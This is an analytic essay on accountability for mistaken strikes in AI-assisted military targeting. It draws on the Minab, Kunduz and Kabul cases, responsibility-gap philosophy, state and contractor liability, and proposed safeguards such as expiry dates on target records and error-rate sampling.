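The commander made several such choices. He decided how many targets to attack each day and how many people would check them, and he may have decided how confident the software had to be before it listed a building. He or his superiors also chose the software. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall compared three general-purpose language models in simulated conflicts and found that they differed widely in how often they picked civilian targets. He concluded that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Those models are now old, but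 his conclusion does not depend on their particular scores.

Simple arithmetic can help judge a staffing decision. Suppose that comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes and catches half of the mistakes. Checking 10,000 targets would take about 1,670 hours, which the same 14 reviewers could work during the campaign. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the checks would prevent about five wrongful strikes, or one for every 330 hours of work. At 0.01 percent, preventing one would take about 3,300 hours, which still seems worthwhile if it spares a hospital. A commander who could have found those 14 people and did not bother would have little defence.

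Tracing blame to an earlier choice works only if that choice made a difference. If the commander had halved the pace of strikes but his officers had gone on reading the same folder, they would have destroyed the hospital a few days later. A critic has to point to something that would have revealed the mistake, such as a fresh image or a call to somebody who knew the city.

The commander may also reply that he had no choice, because his government demanded 1,000 strikes a day. Thompson compares officials who say this to the sea captain in Aristotle who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Such people still choose, but we have to judge them by the options they had. The commander could perhaps have asked for more staff, left out sites with old records, or offered to resign. If his superiors refused every request, much of the blame moves to them.

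Blame for an unforeseen strike may trace back a long way, because an organisation's procedures usually result from many decisions over many years. Tracing it can lead to the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson points out that the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. If, as reported, the commanders saw alerts about old records before the Minab strike and had the authority to wait, they do not have that excuse.

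### The ship's captain

Armed forces have long held that commanders accept responsibility when they accept the job. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy still removes her from command. Filler argues that AI does not change this, and that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice.

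*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes a "blank check", under which a person of high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if nothing but that agreement connected him to their actions. In return, he would enjoy the prestige of the office.

Sparrow objects that it is unjust to punish an officer for something he could not control. This is a strong objection to imprisoning him, but a much weaker one to removing him from command, which requires only a loss of confidence in him. A general also volunteered for his post, which an ordinary soldier may not have done. Responsibility by role is therefore a good basis for disciplinary accountability, but it is little help in deciding whether the commander deserves moral blame.

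Filler's example also depends on fault more than it first appears to. He says the navy removes leaders who have not built a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, but does not punish leaders for every failure. Not building such a crew is a failure to prepare, so the captain's case is partly a case of tracing.

The captain's rule would be hard to apply strictly at high volume. Most captains never have a serious collision, but a commander overseeing 1,000 strikes a day with an error rate of 0.1 percent has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike on his first day. A force that removed him for it would probably need another commander within days. It would be tempted to stop applying the rule, or to let commanders "take responsibility" in words alone. Thompson notes that leaders who do this usually suffer few consequences, and that it often ends the search for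 anyone else at fault.

### The person nearest the mistake

Tracing and role responsibility both direct attention to senior people, but in practice blame often falls on someone junior. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argued that human operators can similarly protect an automated system by absorbing the blame for its failures, although they had little control over it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

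Jackson and Spitler applied the idea to Minab in *The Future of AI in Warfare*, a commentary published in the spring of 2026. They warned that the United States might call the strike human error and treat the matter as closed. So far the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any individual, since it has neither released its findings nor announced any discipline.

In the hypothetical campaign, blaming the officers who approved wrongful strikes can be unfair. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, about nine of the 50 officers will have approved one, and the other 41 may just have had better luck with their targets. Punishing the nine would punish them for bad luck and leave the error rate unchanged. It would be fair to blame an officer who ignored a photograph of ambulances, but the force would still need to find out how many of his colleagues would have ignored it too.

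Filler, who has great faith in command responsibility, shares part of this worry. He describes senior leaders who claim they had too little knowledge or control, which shifts accountability to the operators below them. He also warns that layers of computation and procedure can act as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorised rather than as their own decision. He thinks leaders can resist this by insisting that responsibility stays with them. Elish's examples suggest that this will achieve little if investigators look only at the last person who touched the controls.

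### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some writers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, some accept that they do but see no great cause for concern, and some think they exist and should worry us.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard disputes the common assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise trace the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. Their diagnosis fits the hospital case, since the card index would have produced the same puzzle. But the families of people killed in a strike gain nothing from flexible practices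 if the commander is responsible in principle and nobody ever questions him.

In a 2022 article, another philosopher, Peter Königs, asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one arises and why it would be bad. For the hospital, the first question has a fairly precise answer. Nobody is to blame if the force measured its error rate honestly, hired enough people to check its targets, had good reason for the pace of the campaign, and still hit a hospital that no reasonable check would have found. Such cases can happen in any war, but they should be rare, and a government that claims to have one should be able to produce the measurements.

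In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that such a gap can even be welcome. Some choices are wrong in one way or another whatever we do, and making them is a heavy burden that machines can sometimes take away. This idea is attractive for a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, but much less so in war, where the burden of deciding to kill is one of the few things that may make a commander hesitate. The commander would also be the one relieved, while the victims' relatives would lose the person they could have questioned.

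### Refusing a more accurate system

Avoiding AI does not free a commander from blame. Filler considers a commander who keeps to a predictable but less discriminating human process when he could use an AI system that is more precise and tightly constrained, but less proven. If he does so to keep his conscience clear, Filler argues, he has accepted avoidable harm. If staff without software chose the wrong target 1 percent of the time, and software reduced this to 0.1 percent, refusing the software in a campaign of 1,000 strikes would mean ten wrongful strikes instead of one.

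Sparing nine people or families in each such campaign is a strong argument for using the software, but only if the number of strikes stays the same. The commander loses that benefit if he uses the software to attack ten times as many targets. He also needs evidence that the software is more accurate, which may take thousands of careful checks. Filler himself says that a simple and predictable system can be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands.

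Sparrow thinks accuracy would not be enough in any case. He observes that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, yet nobody thinks this makes it right to send the child. His comparison is stronger against a weapon that makes its own choices than against software that draws up a list for officers to check, because the commander can accept the software and still make sure the list is checked. Even if it would have been wrong to refuse a better tool, the commander can still be wrong to use it carelessly.

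Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reject the assumption that calm, precise killing is a moral improvement. In a 2023 article on autonomous weapons, they examined the history of systematic killing, which includes some of the worst atrocities on record. They argued that such weapons encourage people to value their targets less and weaken the moral agency of those who kill. The same objection can be made to the calculations in this debate, since a commander who thinks of the hospital as part of a 0.1 percent error rate may have stopped thinking about the patients.

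The atrocities in that history were mostly deliberate, and the strike on the hospital was a mistake, so the comparison is limited. Counting mistakes can also protect civilians, because it gives critics evidence that a commander accepted a risk he could have reduced. But Renic and Schwarz are right that it is dangerous to get used to expecting a certain number of wrongful deaths. If the commander sees the hospital as one of the ten mistakes he had planned for, he has no reason to ask what caused it, and the next list will have the same fault.

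## Can the state, the military or the supplier answer when no individual does?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no soldier or commander is guilty of anything. The families of the people killed in the hospital would therefore not have to prove what the commander knew, but they would need a court with the power to hear their case, and most victims of American, Israeli or Iranian attacks do not have one. The military can still discipline its own members, and some families might be able to sue the company that supplied the software.

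### Responsible without a guilty person

Under Article 4 of the general rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, which is about cyber weapons, uses this article to argue that if a military command put a system into service, the state is responsible for what the system did, regardless of who or what carried out the attack.

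A software company's engineers are not a state organ, even if they work at a military headquarters. Article 8 makes a state responsible for outsiders' conduct only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) interprets "control" strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels merely because it had financed and equipped them and helped to select their targets. This limit would rarely matter for a mistaken air strike, because even if an engineer made the error, the strike was carried out by the armed forces, which are a state organ.

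The state must also have broken a rule. Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike treats the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so hitting a working hospital violates it, even by honest mistake. The United States applies a more lenient test, under which an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably believed in good faith that the target was military. It would struggle to call that belief reasonable if nobody had checked the database since before the war. But if the force had made every feasible check, the government could say that it had broken no rule and owed nothing. The state would then have the same excuse as the commander, and premise 4 would be true of organisations as well as people.

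Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, point out that states owe nothing to civilians they harm lawfully, and that victims of unlawful attacks often go unpaid too. One reason is that, after an unlawful attack, the claim usually belongs to the victim's government, which normally decides whether to bring it, what to settle for and how much to pass on. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of war "depersonalized". In human rights and investment law, by contrast, the injured person can bring the claim and receive the money.

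Human rights law may not offer a way round this. *Collateral Damages*, an article on compensating civilians in asymmetric wars, notes that this law tends to target intentional abuses such as torture, not negligent acts.

A state can also settle with another government without telling its own legislature or public who authorised the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* observes that the rules on state responsibility do not require this disclosure. The families might receive compensation without ever learning why the hospital was on the target list.

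### Why so few claims reach a court

The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states, but only if both have agreed to its jurisdiction. The United States and Israel withdrew their general consent in the mid-1980s. Iran's general consent, given in 2023, covers only disputes about the immunity of states and their property. Iran could previously sue the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty, but Washington announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty.

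The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and none of the three countries has joined it. It can order reparations only against someone it has convicted, so it cannot help families when nobody is guilty of a crime.

Victims can sue in another country's courts, but those courts normally cannot hear a case against a foreign state over what its armed forces did in war. Italian judges made an exception for victims of Nazi Germany. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, even though nobody denied that the atrocities were crimes.

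That ruling could be a serious obstacle for Iran. In November 2026 an Iranian vice president, Majid Ansari, said Iran had gone to courts in the United States and four European countries over the Minab strike. Some lawsuits had been filed and others were still being registered, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik, which is Russian state media, was relaying Iran's Press TV, and its report doesn't name the courts or the defendants. Immunity would be a smaller problem if some defendants were companies.

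According to Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states*, Ansari also said that a complaint about the June 2025 war had reached the Iran-US Claims Tribunal and that another, about the February 2026 attack, was nearly ready. The two countries set up the tribunal in 1981, in an agreement in which the United States also pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. A claim based on that pledge would concern the decision to attack Iran, so the tribunal might never need to examine why anyone thought the school was a naval building.

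Iranian courts have awarded nearly $300 billion against the United States, according to a judiciary official quoted by Israel National News. American courts have awarded tens of billions of dollars against Iran under a US law that removes immunity from countries Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism. Neither government accepts the other's judgments, so plaintiffs who win depend mostly on the assets their own country can seize.

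The obvious alternative is to sue in the attacker's own courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that people can sue the US federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not for harm arising from combat in wartime. American judges are also reluctant to review the choice of a target. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question that judges should not decide.

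Israeli law bars damages claims over combat operations. Another rule bars most claims by residents of Gaza, which Israel designated enemy territory in 2014. Israel's Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2022.

National courts can do more. In 2022 a district court in The Hague found the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it treated the compound as a military target. That approach would help the hospital's families, because they could prove that the building was a hospital, and the state, which holds the target folder, would then have to justify attacking it.

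### Payments without an admission

Governments sometimes pay victims while denying that they owe anything. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996, before the court ruled. Without admitting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

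Afghan families received far less after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The US military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. One likely reason is that Iran had a case before an international court, while the Afghan families had no way to insist on more. Bargaining power also helped the UN, which received $10.5 million from Israel in 2010 for damage to UN buildings in Gaza, again without an admission of liability.

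The US military calls its payments expressions of condolence or sympathy. In 2019 Congress authorized up to $3 million a year for them, which would cover 500 deaths at the Kunduz rate. Under a separate law, the Foreign Claims Act, people can claim compensation for harm that American forces cause abroad, such as when an army truck on a supply run hits a family's car. The act excludes harm from combat, so a family whose house is bombed by mistake cannot file a claim under it.

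Condolence payments can reach families quickly and without a lawsuit if a commander is willing to make them. But the families have no right to the money and no say in the amount, and the military doesn't have to tell them what went wrong.

### Should states pay even for lawful attacks?

Rebecca Crootof wants to replace this discretion with a duty modelled on tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they committed no crime. In *War Torts* (2016), she proposed that states should answer for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she went further, proposing that states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful.

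If the force that hit the hospital had made every feasible check, the government could argue under the first version that it had violated nothing, but it would have to pay under the second.

In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) argues for a lasting system because states now tend to create a separate claims body for each crisis, such as the one proposed for Ukraine. These bodies help particular groups, often politically popular ones, and leave out everyone else. Such a body seems unlikely to be created for Iranian schoolchildren killed by an American missile.

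Crootof expects that the duty to pay will give states a reason to harm fewer civilians. Critics of payment without blame worry that it does the opposite, by putting a price on civilian deaths that a rich state can afford. Who is right depends partly on the size of the payment. Suppose reviewers cost $100 an hour, and a mistaken strike kills 42 people, as the Kunduz attack did. At an error rate of one in 10,000, preventing one such strike would take 3,300 hours of image checks and cost $330,000. Paying the families at the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death would cost only $252,000, so a government that cared only about money would skip the checks. At the lower of the two Flight 655 rates, $150,000 per death, the payments would total $6.3 million, and checking would be much cheaper than paying.

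The objection is therefore a good argument against low payments but a weaker one against war torts, because families today usually receive a low payment or nothing. Even high payments might not change how officers behave, because the money would come from the treasury and not from the people who decided to skip the checks.

Paying regardless of fault also removes one reason to investigate, because a state could send the money without finding out why the hospital was in the database. Crootof wants war torts to work alongside war crimes, as tort law works alongside criminal law within a country, so a payment need not end the search for a culprit. But a government that had already paid could more easily call the matter closed. States would also have to agree to the system, and those that bomb most would have the least to gain from joining.

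### Kunduz and Kabul

A military can discipline its own members without a foreign court or a treaty. Two American inquiries into mistakes made without mass automation show what such discipline can achieve.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The charity had given US forces the coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew was looking for an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres away.

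US Central Command's inquiry found a series of failures. The crew had left without a proper briefing, and its aircraft did not have the no-strike list loaded. A data link then failed. The crew moved away from the city because it thought someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, and from there the coordinates it had been given pointed to an open field. It looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. Just before firing, it sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

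The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted nobody. The penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. Central Command said that some of them had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Doctors Without Borders said the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths.

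An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Troops were expecting a bomb attack on the airport. They had watched Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistaken his errands for preparations. Those eight hours are more than 300 times the 86 seconds available per target in the hypothetical campaign.

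The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. A child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, had publicly called himself "fully responsible" for the strike. But he and another commander recommended that nobody be disciplined, and the defence secretary agreed.

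Blame can be spread among many people even without automation or a large number of strikes. The Kunduz attack was a single strike that at least three groups of people could have stopped. That did not prevent accountability, since the inquiry could match particular failures to particular people, and the military punished 16 of them. The Kabul strike had one target and plenty of time for review, yet nobody was punished. The outcomes differed partly because the two inquiries reached different findings, and partly because decisions about punishment were left to commanders who had reason to be lenient.

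The number of strikes makes more difference after the strike. Central Command published more than 3,000 pages on Kunduz almost seven months after the attack. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a ten-day campaign of 10,000 strikes would require ten such inquiries. Someone would also have to discover the mistakes. Doctors Without Borders had surviving staff who could describe the attack, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake in Kabul only after The New York Times had published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker. Most families in a large campaign will have neither an organization's witnesses nor a newspaper's investigation to help them.

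An inquiry's scope can also rule out discipline. The Army's investigation of the Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait recommended no disciplinary action. An official said that investigators had looked for facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. One of the wounded soldiers told the Associated Press that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

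Just Security argues that the United States has a legal duty to investigate Minab thoroughly and publish the result. The duty to investigate is well established, and under the Pentagon's own rules a credible allegation is enough to trigger it. The rules that Just Security cites contain much less about publication. Publication matters to families because they receive no compensation when someone is disciplined and have no part in the proceedings, so a published finding of wrongdoing may be all they get from the process.

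### Suing the supplier

American courts have dismissed one case about a military system that helped identify targets. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes' combat system, claiming that the system's design was defective. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims. It held that the military owes no duty of care to the people it attacks in combat, and that imposing such a duty on its suppliers would make little sense. The case never went to trial, so no court determined whether the design was at fault or whether, as Kahn and colleagues' account suggests, the crew had rejected a correct identification. No court is publicly known to have tried a claim against a targeting-software company since.

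Suppliers also rely on the government-contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected from such state-law claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

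In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that this protection has limits. A Taliban operative working for the contractor Fluor had set off a bomb at Bagram in 2016, and an injured American soldier, Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The court let the case go ahead by six votes to three. The majority held that working in a war zone does not protect a contractor from being sued for something the military neither ordered nor authorised.

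The majority also repeated *Boyle*'s example of a government order for an air conditioner. If the order specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still have a duty under state law to include a safety feature. The government might likewise order software that ranks targets quickly without requiring it to warn users about old records. The table applies the two rulings to that missing warning.

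| What the contract says about old records | Can the supplier use the defence? | What the families would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The software must flag them, but it does not | Probably not, because it departed from its instructions | That a warning would have stopped the strike |
| Nothing | Generally not | That state law required a warning, and that one would have stopped the strike |
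| The government approved a precise design without a warning and knew the danger | Probably yes | Nothing, because the claim would fail |

Palantir's contracts reportedly make the government mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir and the government cannot sign away the rights of families who were not party to the contracts, but the company could use these terms to argue that checking the data was not its job.

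Families abroad would face obstacles that Hencely did not. He was an American soldier suing under South Carolina law in a state where two Fluor subsidiaries were based. Iranian families would have to persuade a judge that an American state's law covers a missile strike in Iran, and the government could try to keep the target folder out of court as a state secret. The officer's approval of the strike would be another obstacle, because the Supreme Court left room to block a claim when the conduct at issue is really the military's own decision, and a supplier would argue that the choice of target was the military's.

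The dissenting judges in *Hencely* feared that a contractor would defend itself by blaming the military, which could force the government to hand over sensitive documents and force officers to testify. Such disclosure might be the families' best reason to sue, since a supplier trying to avoid paying would want to show who else had failed to check the record.

Congress could close this route by passing a law that overrules *Hencely*. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could instead protect only contractors who follow specific government orders. Suppliers may also pass the risk back to the government by charging more, and contractors are expected to reconsider their prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Taxpayers would then cover some of the damages, but suppliers would still have a reason to add a warning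 about old records if it could lower their own risk.

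## What would keep a person answerable when strikes run into the thousands?

Naming a person responsible for each strike does little for accountability unless that person had both the information and the power to prevent a mistake. Many proposed safeguards supply only one of the two. For the hypothetical hospital, the most useful rule would be an expiry date on target records, because someone would then have to check the building again. For the campaign as a whole, it would be a requirement that an officer measure the error rate and have the power to stop the strikes. Neither the main US directive on autonomous weapons nor Australia's policy on military AI explicitly states either rule.

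### Limits on area, time and number

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states limit how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate, so that a person can judge each specific attack. In a working paper for the final round of expert talks at the UN, the ICRC (2026) also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It asked states to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars, which are military however they are being used. A swarm that may attack only radars is unlikely to bomb a hospital. But a barracks is also military by nature, so the restriction would not protect patients in a hospital that the database lists as a barracks.

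Limiting the area and number of strikes covered by each authorisation could help more. Suppose the commander may authorise at most 100 strikes at a time, in one district and for one day. The campaign would need 100 authorisations, and if he spent an hour on each, he would work ten hours a day for ten days. An hour is too short to check 100 targets properly, but it is long enough to find the district's hospitals on an ordinary map and compare them with the target list. After a wrongful strike, investigators would know who had authorised the attacks in that district and could ask him what he had checked beforehand.

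The force would lose time whenever it found a target outside the district, because someone would have to authorise a new attack. An enemy who worked out where the boundary ran could also move across it. To avoid these problems, a government might set the limits so wide that they restrict nothing. If one authorisation covers a whole city for a month, or renews automatically every night, investigators can still find out who signed it, but the signer had no reason to look at any particular street.

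The ICRC's proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so they would not apply if officers had approved the strike on the hospital from a list. A force could still choose to put the same limits on its lists.

### Expiry dates on target records

Under this rule, each record would carry the date when somebody last compared the target with a recent image. The record would expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days for a building in a city, and the software would then block the target from strike lists until an analyst confirmed it again. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old data. With an expiry date, a commander who wanted to hit a target with an expired record would have to override the block in his own name and give a reason.

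This does well on both information and power. If the hospital's record was still valid, investigators would question the analyst who confirmed it, because that analyst had seen an image and could have corrected the label. If the record had lapsed, they would question the commander who overrode the block, because he would have known that nobody had checked, even if he did not know about the hospital.

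Most of the work would come before the war. Three or four analysts working ordinary office hours could spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 records every 90 days. If the force left it all to the last week, it would need 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts. These figures assume the images are already available. Even a recent image may not be enough, since an office block with a clinic inside can look like any other from above.

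Staff could easily reduce the check to clicking a button marked "confirmed". A useful rule would require the analyst to attach the new image and enter the result in the database that planners use, so that the result isn't lost, as the remarks about the Minab site reportedly were. Commanders could also defeat the rule by overriding thousands of lapsed records with one signature just before a war. The rule could require a separate override for each target, partly to make mass overrides slow and embarrassing.

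### A name on every strike

Requiring a named officer to approve strikes barely slows them, and it ensures that an inquiry can find out who gave approval. But the officer may have had the power to refuse and no reason to do so.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, imagines such an officer. At 2:47 a.m. he has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom he has met, have studied the target for 16 hours. His legal adviser has 30 seconds to give advice. The officer doesn't know whether to apply his own country's standard or the ally's, so he improvises a procedure. If the strike went wrong, he would answer for it under Australian law, while the people who knew most about the target would answer to another government.

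The article suggests procedures that units could try. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising the strike. If this took ten seconds per strike, it would add less than three hours in total to a day of 1,000 strikes. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a certain level of risk. The lawyer would ask five set questions, starting with whether the force can tell that the target is lawful without relying on the AI.

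The lawyer's question about independent evidence is the only one of these procedures likely to save the hospital. The confidence score might be high and the model correctly named, and the second officer might read the same wrong folder as the first, so that the second signature adds a name but no information. Even the lawyer's question could become a formality if the usual answer is "yes" and nobody has to say what the independent evidence is.

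An approving officer's signature would mean more if he had to state which evidence he had examined and how old it was. The approval form should also let him answer that he doesn't have enough information. If a superior orders the strike anyway, the superior's name should go on the form. An officer who signs for a batch of several hundred targets can fairly answer for the whole batch only if he had time to look for weak records and could remove individual targets without rejecting the entire list.

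### Records of what each reviewer saw

An officer's memory of a busy night is poor evidence, and he has an interest in remembering it favourably. Software could instead record which images, warnings and recommendations were on his screen, and for how long. The Cove article proposes a similar record for reviews after each strike, covering the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Units would send these records to a higher headquarters, which could look for patterns.

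Automatic records hardly slow anyone down. They would show who had the information, though they would not have saved the hospital by themselves. For Minab, they might settle whether the staff who trusted Maven saw the same alerts as the commanders who bypassed them.

Records of how strikes are reviewed would make it harder for senior officers to claim ignorance. If a weekly summary shows that reviewers spend 20 seconds on each target, the commander can act on that before anything goes wrong. Because this gives him a motive not to collect the information, keeping the records would have to be compulsory. Somebody outside his command should hold a copy, or the people under investigation could decide what investigators see.

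Recording how long an officer spends on each file can mislead, because a file may stay open while the officer does something else. If superiors praise long reviews, officers will learn to leave files open. A better test of attention is to slip in some false targets whose photographs clearly show a school or an ambulance, and count how many the officer rejects. Airport security services similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The force would need a reliable way to remove the false targets before anyone attacked them.

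### Enough people to do the reviewing

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for ten minutes each requires at least 14 people. A staffing rule would limit strikes to what the reviewers on duty could handle, for example by allowing each of them to approve no more than six targets an hour. If half the reviewers were ill, the force could approve only half as many strikes.

The commander knows how many reviewers he has and how many strikes he has ordered, and he can slow down or ask for more staff. If he exceeded the limit, investigators could easily show that he knew and that he had the power to prevent it. But this makes him answerable only for hurrying the reviews, and slower reviews would not have corrected the hospital's folder.

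Authorised posts can stay empty. An October report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of the ten posts authorised in 2023, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. US Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. A staffing rule should therefore count only the people on duty on a given day who have no other job to do at the same time.

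### An officer who answers for the error rate

A force could also appoint one officer to measure how often its targets are wrong. He would have a random sample checked, report the result, and stop or slow the strikes if the error rate passed a limit the force had set beforehand. After a wrongful strike, he would have to show what he had measured and what he did about it.

The more randomly chosen targets the commander checks, the more likely he is to find a mistake. If *p* is the share of targets that are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen target is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, that second figure must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

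| Share of targets that are wrong | Random checks needed | Hours of work at ten minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 |

Five reviewers could do 299 checks in one 12-hour shift, so a force that skips the checks has no serious excuse if one target in 100 turns out to be wrong. Detecting an error rate of one in 1,000 would take 14 reviewers about three days. If the strikes had already begun, the force would by then have hit 3,000 targets, about three of them wrongly. The officer should therefore have as many targets as possible checked before the campaign starts.

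Random checks are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 299 has only about a one-in-four chance of including a mistake. If the hospital is the only wrong target among 10,000, the chance is 3 percent, and the officer would have to check 9,500 targets to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. (The last row of the table gives a larger number because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of targets.)

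The calculation also assumes that a checker always recognises a mistake. If he recognises only half of them, finding an error rate of one in 100 takes 598 checks instead of 299. If he only rereads the folder, he won't find the hospital however many checks he makes.

The officer is more likely to find mistakes if he concentrates on the targets most likely to be wrong. Suppose the list contains ten mistakes, all among 1,000 records that nobody has updated for years. The error rate in that group is one in 100, so 299 checks there would probably find a mistake, whereas the same number spread across the whole list probably would not. He should still check some targets at random, in case he is wrong about where the mistakes are. When he finds a mistake, he can look for its cause and then for other targets with the same fault.

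Measuring the error rate protects nobody if the force carries on regardless of the result, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender's lists. A maximum error rate set in advance would have forced a senior officer to choose openly between stopping and raising the maximum. An officer who answers for the error rate should also have to measure it against the legal definition of a target. Otherwise, he can report a low rate by using a looser test, such as whether someone is affiliated with Hamas.

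He would need a new sample whenever the system changed. The Cove article similarly proposes considering a new legal review when somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a targeting system. For example, error rates measured while Maven used Claude may not hold once another model replaces Claude.

This officer could become a scapegoat if he had to report the error rate but could not stop the strikes. He could also end up approving strikes without scrutiny if his career depended on the commander running the campaign. Giving him the power to pause strikes, and a superior outside the campaign, would reduce both risks. However, he may sometimes pause a campaign over a false alarm, and soldiers could die as a result.

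### What American rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version (2023) aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that its core has not changed since the 2012 original. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive also requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

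If a swarm hit the hospital, investigators could therefore identify the officials who approved the weapon and the commander who chose the area. But the directive sets no limit on the size of that area or the age of the target data. A commander could comply by releasing the swarm over a single airfield or over a city.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The memorandum also says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but that passage concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not mistaken strikes abroad.

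CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could bring software such as Maven under rules that now focus on the weapon at the end. The change would matter a great deal in the hospital case, because the missile worked correctly and the mistake was in the data.

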